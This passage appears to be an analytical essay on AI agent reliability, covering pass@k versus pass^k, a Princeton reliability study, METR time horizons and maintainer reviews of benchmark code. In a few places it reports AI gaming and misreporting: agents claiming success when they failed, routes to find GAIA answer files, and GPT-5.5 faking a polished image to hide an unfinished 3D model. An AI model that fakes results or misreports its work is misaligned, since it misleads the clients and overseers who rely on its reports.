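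Testers can tell the two apart by running every task five times. Agent A solves 60% of the tasks at least once, and the same 60% all five times. Agent B has a chance of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of solving a given task at least once, and a chance of 0.6⁵, or 8%, of solving it all five times. Researchers write pass@k for the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* runs, and pass^k ("pass hat k") for the share that it solves in all *k*. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a single task, and the bar stands for an average over all tasks, then

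$$\text{pass@}k = \overline{1-(1-p)^k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \overline{p^{\,k}}$$

With one run, both equal the ordinary success rate. A related score describes consistency, which is how far repeated runs of the same agent on the same task end the same way:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \overline{(2p-1)^2}$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04.

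Real agents fall between getting the same result on every run of a task and having an even chance on every task. METR found that GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That gives a pass^6 (the share of tasks solved in all six runs) of about 33% and a pass@6 (the share solved at least once in six runs) of about 67%. An agent with an even chance on every task would get 2% and 98%.

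pass^k can't be higher than the success rate, which is agent A's case, or lower than the success rate to the power *k*, which is agent B's. A published pair of scores therefore gives a rough idea of which agent a model resembles. The essay Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* collects several such pairs from 2026. On the banking version of τ-bench, a customer service test, GPT-5.5 solves about 37% of tasks in a single run and 21% in four runs out of four. An agent like B would manage only 2%, so most of GPT-5.5's failures there seem to belong to particular tasks. On TaxBench, a test built from real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro gets about 78% in a single run and 29% in five out of five. But 0.78⁵ is 29%, the lowest value possible. Tax questions differ in difficulty, so it is hard to believe that the model had the same 78% chance on all of them. Perhaps someone calculated the 29% from the average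 instead of counting it.

### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

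Every agent did every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the team set the "temperature" to zero, which switches off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. The remaining differences came from things like rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers. To test changed conditions, the team used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write five versions of each task's instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs the team injected simulated faults into 20% of tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. Agents rated their own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, and the team used GPT-4o to check the run records for broken rules.

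The team calculated twelve metrics in four groups. Four measure consistency: whether runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same. Three measure robustness by dividing the success rate under one altered condition (faults, changed interfaces or reworded instructions) by the ordinary success rate. Two measure safety, based on how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is.

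The other three describe predictability. Calibration is high when an agent's confidence matches its success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

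Rabanser and colleagues conclude that success rates rose greatly over two years but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. They publish the detailed scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The GAIA figures below come from its *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench figures come from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

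| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Success rate | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
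| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The GPT-5.2 in the table is the version the study lists as non-reasoning. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

### Whether consistency has really stood still

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had lower outcome consistency than Claude 3 Haiku, a small model two years older. But the formula gives the highest score to a model that fails a task every time, and Claude 3 Haiku failed most GAIA tasks every time. Knowing that an agent fails consistently may help someone decide which tasks to keep away from it, but most employers would rather know how likely it is to repeat a success.

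That can be worked out from the published scores. Two runs of a task end differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is half of 1 − (2*p* − 1)². Five runs understate the spread by a fifth on average, so with *C* for the outcome consistency score,

$$\text{chance that two runs differ} = \frac{5}{4} \times \frac{1-C}{2}$$

When GPT-5.5 attempts the same GAIA task twice, there is a 25% chance that one run succeeds and the other fails. Subtracting half of that from its success rate gives the chance that both runs succeed, about 50%. So when GPT-5.5 has solved a GAIA task once, it has roughly an 80% chance of solving it again. The same calculation gives about 60% for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, and 94% for the agent with the highest success rate on GAIA (79%). On τ-bench, the chances of a repeat success for the three models in the table are 64%, 89% and 93%.

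By this measure, consistency has improved a good deal. The Princeton scores show a flat trend partly because of how the formula works. As a model improves from solving almost nothing to solving almost everything, its score starts high, falls while it solves many tasks only some of the time, and then rises again. The GAIA results fit this pattern. The lowest scorers, at 0.58, have success rates around a third, while the four most successful agents all score 0.83 or 0.84. Still, GPT-5.5 is well below those four, and one in five of its successes on GAIA would not repeat.

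(Older figures for the same study look worse because of a mistake. In the preprint, the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The outcome consistency of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, reported to their blog's readers is therefore really the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The final version also closed several routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the answer file online.)

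Agents vary more in how they reach a result than in the result itself. They tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. The order matters if something interrupts the run. For example, an agent that charges a customer's card before checking the stock could leave the customer charged for an unavailable item. Resource use also varies, and GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average across runs of the same task.

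Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs.

### Confidence that rises with the success rate

The study's overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, with safety kept separate. Averaged over both benchmarks, it rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5. Nearly all of that increase came from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.82. Robustness rose only from 0.92 to 0.96, and consistency was 0.72 for both models.

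Some of that gain does not require better self-knowledge. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded 20.5% of the time with a calibration of 0.33. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 88%. An agent that reported 88% confidence after every task, whatever happened, would have a calibration of 0.73 at GPT-5.2's success rate and 0.92 at GPT-5.5's. The two models' real scores were 0.73 and 0.89. Newer models may be about as confident as earlier ones but succeed more often, which brings their success rates closer to their confidence. Rabanser and colleagues likewise describe all the agents on τ-bench as severely overconfident, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models.

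The results are better on GAIA. Starting from an average confidence of 75%, the same exercise predicts a calibration of 0.58 for GPT-5.2, but the model scored 0.81. It did lower its confidence on a test where it usually failed.

Discrimination is a stricter test, because an agent that reports the same confidence every time scores 0.5 however often it succeeds. On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.41 to 0.72 for the models in the table. On GAIA it has hardly changed in two years, and the agent with the highest success rate scores only 0.57, so its confidence would be almost useless for deciding which answers a person should check. Rabanser and colleagues think discrimination may be easier on τ-bench because the simulated customer's replies give the agent a clue about how well it is doing.

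Compliance with rules improved the most. GPT-4o flagged a broken rule in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's τ-bench runs and in 6% of GPT-5.5's. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Average severity fell only from 0.70 to 0.60, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and GPT-5.5's average is based on a handful of cases.

### Rewording and faults

Agents coped well with faults and changed interfaces, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 in most cases on both. The result for changed interfaces is mildly reassuring, though the changes were small, such as writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" or renaming *flight_number* to *flightNumber*.

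The fault test was gentler than its 20% rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%. In a task with ten tool calls, an agent would meet at least one fault 19% of the time. If every injected fault had reached it, the figure would be 89%. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle an unreliable tool. (Even so, GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its GAIA successes.)

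Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA. The agent with the best overall reliability score there has a success rate of 68.5% with the original instructions and about 53% with the reworded ones, a relative drop of 23%. On τ-bench, most of the newest models lose little. The benchmarks probably differ because an airline agent on τ-bench can do only a few things with a request, however the customer phrases it, while on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

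The delay this would add to a forecast depends on the required success rate. Suppose rewording the instructions reduces an agent's successes by 9%, as it does for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, and that the reduction is the same at every task length. To succeed 50% of the time with reworded instructions, the agent needs a 55% success rate with the original ones. With METR's log-logistic curve (*b* = 0.86) and a doubling time of 4.3 months, reaching that rate takes about six more weeks. The delay is about four months for a required success rate of 80% and nearly 17 months for 90%, because the agent then needs 99% with the original wording. This agent can't reach 95% with reworded instructions even if it always succeeds with the original ones. An agent whose successes fall by 23% can't reach even 80% until it becomes less sensitive to wording.

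GAIA questions differ from METR's tasks, and the loss may shrink as models improve. GPT-5.5 loses much less than GPT-5.2 did. Still, the calculation shows that a constant percentage loss, which hardly affects a 50% horizon, can cap success below the rates employers want.

### What a forecast from success rates assumes

Forecasters who predict office use by extending a trend in success rates assume that the properties in this study will rise too. Arachne Mag points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index is open to this criticism. Nearly all its input scores are single-run success rates, none of its benchmarks report pass^k, and when a model has several scores on one benchmark, the index uses the highest.

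If an agent always succeeded, measuring its reliability separately would be redundant, because it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think it matters little in practice, since current models are far from a 100% success rate and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same success rate can behave as differently as A and B.

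For consistency and calibration, the objection seems stronger than that reply allows. An agent that succeeds again on 94% of the tasks it has solved has little inconsistency left, and the four best agents on GAIA reached similar consistency scores without needing to reach 100%. The objection is much weaker for discrimination and rewording. Among the same four agents, discrimination ranges from 0.57 to 0.80 and robustness to rewording from 0.77 to 0.96, in no obvious order. A higher success rate gives a forecaster some reason to expect repeatable successes, but little reason to expect that agents will detect their own failures.

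In their blog post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if an agent succeeded 99% of the time, people might tolerate the remaining failures even if nobody could predict them. They doubt this holds for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and say those agents need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the curves in the previous section, if an agent succeeds at 16-hour tasks 50% of the time, the longest tasks it could complete 99.9% of the time would take between 1 and 83 seconds.

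They also concede that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. A straight line through their reliability scores reaches 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the overall score rose by 0.15 in 25 months. At that pace, it would reach 1.00 in another 27 months. If the gap to 1.00 instead keeps halving roughly every 26 months, the score would reach 0.99 in almost nine years. Two models are far too few to fit a curve, and a score that averages such different things gives no reason to prefer either curve.

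There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the overall score. The team gave its three parts equal weight, and other weights would produce a different trend. (The team chose the metrics before running the experiments, so it can't have picked them for showing slow progress.) Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one could change the results. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they are when their developers tune them for success. GPT-4o's safety judgments also contain errors.

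GPT-5.5's outcome consistency also differs between the two benchmarks, at 0.60 on one and 0.83 on the other. Princeton University also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's predecessor here is presumably the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, because the version in the table scored clearly lower overall. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the same four groups of metrics, warns that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, the software and the judge. It adds two properties that the Princeton study doesn't measure: whether a system can recover from a failure, and whether people can keep it under control.

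Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. When the team dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent.

### When a second attempt helps

An advantage of inconsistency is that an agent that fails a task may succeed on another attempt. If a checker, such as a program that tests code, can recognise a correct answer, agent B can repeat each task until it passes. It succeeds within five attempts 99% of the time and uses 1.65 attempts on average. Retries don't help agent A, which stays at 60%.

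Without a checker, agent B gains nothing either. It produces five results, about three of them correct, and picking one at random still gives a 60% chance of a correct one. Sometimes a majority vote can replace the checker. If each answer is yes or no, the majority of five is right 68% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy on any task where the agent is right less than half the time, and it doesn't work for actions such as cancelling a flight, which the agent has already carried out by the time anyone compares the results.

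Most real checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose one accepts every correct answer and also lets through 10% of the wrong ones. Of agent B's answers that pass, 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) are correct, or 94%. More retries don't raise that figure, because they produce more chances for a wrong answer to slip through as well as a right one. To get to 99%, the checker would have to let through no more than about 1.5% of wrong answers. (What such a checker costs is a matter for the section on supervision.)

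An agent could also check its own work by doing a task twice and keeping the result it is more confident about. GPT-5.5 solves 63% of GAIA tasks in one attempt and would solve about 75% at least once in two attempts. Its discrimination score on GAIA is 0.76. If that score held for two attempts at the same task, the agent would pick the right one in 76% of the cases where only one is correct, and its success rate would rise to 69%. This gain of six percentage points is about half of what a perfect checker would add. The 69% estimate is probably too optimistic, since much of an agent's discrimination may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task.

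The calculation for agent B also assumes that earlier failures don't affect a new attempt's chance of success. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that on routine office tasks, retries often repeat the wrong answer, models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way, and agents report success even when they fail. Toloka found that the best model reliably completes 52% of the tasks. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding problems, but its result is consistent with METR's, in which GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks in all six attempts.

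Failures of that kind would in principle be easier to plan around, as with agent A. The employer still has to find out which tasks the agent fails, and five or six runs are not many for that. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six runs, so six passes are far from enough to show that the seventh run is safe.

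## The difference between benchmark tasks and real work

An agent can pass a test on every run and still do badly at a job, because the job consists of different tasks. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tidy tasks, which come with full instructions and a clear right answer, and 30% of messy ones. If *w* is the share of tidy tasks in a test or a job, the agent's success rate there is

$$S = w \times p_{\text{tidy}} + (1-w) \times p_{\text{messy}}$$

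An agent that succeeds on 80% of tidy tasks and 30% of untidy ones gets 70% on a test that is 80% tidy, but 45% in a job that is 30% tidy. The 25-point difference comes entirely from distribution shift, here a difference in the mix of tasks. With METR's log-logistic curve and a doubling time of 4.3 months, raising the 45% to 70% would take about seven and a half months of progress.

The mix of tasks also affects the trend. If developers raise the success rate on tidy tasks to 95% but don't improve it on messy ones, the test score rises by 12 points, to 82%, while the success rate in the job rises by only 4.5 points, to 49.5%.

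A forecaster could correct for this by weighting the success rate on each kind of task by that kind's share of the job. But few employers know those shares. And if the test includes none of the messiest kind of task, nobody knows the success rate on those either, so reweighting can't account for them.

### What makes a test task tidy

METR has listed the ways its tasks are tidier than most work. Automatic scoring restricts the form an answer can take and leaves little to judgment. No task involves working with or against another agent, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. Few tasks limit the resources an agent can use or penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would be more expensive.

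The tasks also require little prior context. Fixes to METR's own software require more, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make them as the maintainers did. METR ran three models from 2024 on five of these problems, and their success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If that still holds, an agent with a 16-hour time horizon can do what a maintainer does in somewhere between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes. The difference is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the time horizon, or 10 to 18 months. However, METR tested the models on very few problems, and the models are old.

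Thomas Kwa of METR notes that most months-long work involves other people, while every METR task is self-contained. A "three-year time horizon" could therefore mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one alone, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Lee expects these complications to matter more as tasks get longer, so the abilities people can measure may increasingly differ from the ones they care about.

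### Constant gaps and growing gaps

If time horizons are shorter in real work than on the test by a constant factor, this delays a forecast in the same way as requiring a higher success rate. For a factor of 40, the delay formula gives 5.3 doublings, or about 23 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

If the horizon grows more slowly in real work than on the test, the gap keeps widening. For example, if it doubles every 4 months on the test and every 8 months in real work, then in two years the test horizon grows 64-fold and the real-work horizon 8-fold. Two horizons that started out equal would then differ by a factor of 8, and after four years by a factor of 64.

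This is how many months agents would need to reach a month-long (167-hour) horizon in real work:

| Horizon in real work today | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (no gap) | 14 | 27 |
| 24 minutes (40 times shorter) | 35 | 70 |

Testing one model on both tidy and messy tasks shows how big the gap is at that moment. To find out whether it is growing, researchers have to test several generations of models on both, and few have done so.

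### How benchmark makers choose tasks

Like most benchmark makers, METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, according to Kwa. Such tasks help to tell models apart, but they make progress look faster than it is across a whole job. Suppose a job has 100 tasks. Agents can already do 40, will learn another 30 over the next two years, and will learn the last 30 later. A benchmark drawn from the middle group would go from 0% to 100% in two years, while the share of the job that agents can do would go from 40% to 70%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a similar bias as plausible for whole fields, if people tend to write benchmarks for fields where progress is about to happen.

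Automatic scoring creates a second bias. AI companies train models on tasks that a program can score, reinforcing whatever led to high scores, so they can train on any task that METR can score automatically. Kwa argues that to write such tasks without overstating the models' abilities at all, METR would have to build more realistic training material than the AI companies do, which is hard.

A narrow test makes this worse. *How to game the METR plot* reports that METR's original suite had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise a model's measured horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at other long tasks.

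Both biases can produce a growing gap as well as a constant one. If companies train more on scorable tasks each year, success rates will rise faster on those tasks than on the rest.

### Messier tasks in METR's own suite

In its original study, METR looked for such a gap among its own tasks. It rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 signs of messiness, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time, and gave one point for each sign present. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

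Agents did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8% relative to what task length would predict. If that relation stayed linear, the success rate at 9 points would be 47% lower than on an average METR task, and at 15 points it would be close to zero. But messiness explained only a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain, and METR had no tasks that messy to test this.

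METR compared several generations of models and found no growing gap in success rates between messier and tidier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in roughly two years in both the messier and the tidier half. This is the best evidence from METR's own suite that messiness only delays progress. However, the analysis covers models only up to early 2025, and even the messier half was tidy compared with most jobs.

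### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Software projects offer a natural way to compare automatic scoring with human judgment. Anyone who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it or sends it back. Many benchmarks replace the maintainer with tests that the code has to pass.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each problem, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points, about what its one-hour time horizon would suggest. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

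Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, two had other quality problems, and one didn't properly do what the task required. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair them, a third of the time the original work took. Four is a small sample, and even if half of all such submissions were fit to merge, METR would have a 6% chance of finding none among four. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR put little effort into telling the agent about them. METR tested only one model, so it couldn't measure whether the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge was growing.

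A later comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used more models and real maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 of the problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and METR didn't tell them which submissions came from an AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its work accepted therefore scores 50%.

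Even on this generous scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones (standard error 2.7). About half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would have failed the review. Some were merely badly written, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR calls this a roughly sevenfold overstatement, equivalent to 2.8 doublings or a 12-month delay. The factor ranged from 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4 minutes against 2) to about 20 for GPT-5 (39 minutes against 2), whose code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models. All these horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

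There is also weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster.

Most of the 9.6 points could appear even if maintainers' extra demands stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about a third of the problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, passed on about two thirds. If the extra demands always divided the odds of success by three, maintainers would accept 14% of the first model's solutions and 40% of the second's. The gap between the test score and the acceptance rate would grow from 19 to 27 points, or about 6 points a year. The same reduction in odds takes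 more percentage points off a score in the middle of the scale than off one near either end.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also says that the automatic tests in a pull request may be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in one of 27 problems, far too few to close the gap.

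All of this describes models from 2024 and 2025. SWE-bench Verified is now of little use for newer ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on its material, and recommends a different test.

### Building the maintainer's judgment into a benchmark

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor benchmark that tries to score what the maintainers in METR's study cared about. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built it with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. They created 150 tasks, with each maintainer spending more than 40 hours per task, and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality.

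One of the tasks is to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each longer warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line of each longer warning would go to the new destination, so the maintainer would refuse to merge the code.

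In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led the benchmark with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. The June and November scores don't form a trend because the benchmark changed in between, but both show that the best models still lose about half the available points when the scoring includes a maintainer's standards.

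FrontierCode applies those standards with tests and language models, so companies can train on this kind of scoring too. If they do, the gap METR measured may well shrink. Forecasters would then learn less from the benchmark about the standards maintainers never wrote down.

### Computer use, driving and other fields

AI performance can also differ between kinds of work. In 2025, METR estimated time horizons across several fields, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. The horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent has to click through ordinary programs and websites.

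They grew about equally fast, though, so computer use seemed to be on the same path, about two years behind. This agrees with the delay formula, which gives 23 months for a factor of 40 and 29 months for a factor of 100. The estimates for computer use are rough because METR had only overall scores for most benchmarks and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. The developers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures they studied to inaccurate mouse clicks, which might be much easier to fix than a lack of general ability.

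Newer models have improved considerably at computer use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and takes about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Scores on this new version of the test can't be placed on METR's 2025 chart, but the factor of 40 to 100 should no longer be treated as current.

Self-driving was the exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, a time horizon grows 2.3-fold in two years, while a doubling time of 4 months gives 64-fold growth. Self-driving was also the only field for which METR had data from actual use instead of a benchmark. A single field is weak evidence, and driving differs from office work in many other ways, but it is a clear example of a growing gap between benchmark results and performance in actual use.

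METR compared the growth of AI capabilities across fields and found similar rates in most of them, but it could not compare benchmarks with real work in the same field. METR says it doesn't know how large the gap between the two is, or whether it is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in these benchmarks.

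In some fields, the time horizon doesn't work as a measure. Models answer questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. On one test of freelance programming, a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to paid work. It uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would find the AI's at least as good.

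When the index was released, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, all within eight months. These scores are far below those on most benchmarks, but they are rising quickly.

Going from 2.5% to 15.8% multiplies the odds of success by about seven. On METR's curve, an agent whose time horizon doubles every 4.3 months would roughly triple its odds on any given task over eight months. So there is no sign here that AI improves more slowly on messier work. But some of the sevenfold increase must come from better software and a larger budget. A second agent now criticises each draft until it approves one or the budget runs out, and Fable 5 had $150 per project, against $50 for other models.

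The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. The developers tuned the AI judge on older models until its average score matched the human average of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while the human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. Any judge is likely to do worse on cases it wasn't tuned on, but scores two to three times too high are a large error. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. To notice this, the judge would have had to open and explore the 3D file, which AI models are still weak at. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, but a forecaster who took its scores at face value would have seen a jump from 3% to almost 19%, when the human judges saw a rise to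 only 8%.

Projects that took freelancers longer were no harder for the agents. The models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The delay formula needs a time horizon, so it can't be applied to this kind of work. A forecast of when agents will complete month-long software tasks is also little help in predicting when they will be able to transcribe music.

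Even these projects leave out parts of many real jobs, because Scale Labs excluded any that required physical work or contact with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole occupations.

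Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but work can meet two thirds of the criteria and still be unusable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of those newer models nor any of the four others tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its own capabilities index at the time.

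A much larger study suggests that progress is at least broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. It found that AI mostly improves gradually at many tasks at once, rather than mastering narrow groups of tasks in sudden jumps. We would expect a different result if AI were improving quickly at tidy tasks but not at messy ones. But the study includes only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, which leaves out much of what makes jobs messy.

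### Witkin's critique of METR's graph

Some critics think METR's data can't support a forecast at all. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work, which METR admits. No model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

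However, that figure reflects both messiness and task length. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in the messier half rose by 40 points, so the best models must have been above 30% there. The longer tasks lowered the average.

Witkin's second complaint is contamination, meaning that models may have memorised solutions to some of the tasks. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public.

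He is harshest about the human completion times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them by the hour, so slow work earned them more. (They could earn bonuses for finishing quickly, including one for beating every other tester, which should have offset some of that.)

In a note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa answers several of these points without mentioning Witkin. Kwa agrees that the horizon of any particular model is imprecise, but considers the growth rate the most important result. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that get worse with length would barely change the doubling time. The arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend, since a factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest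 tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true range would be about 12 doublings, and the measured doubling time would be about 8% too short.

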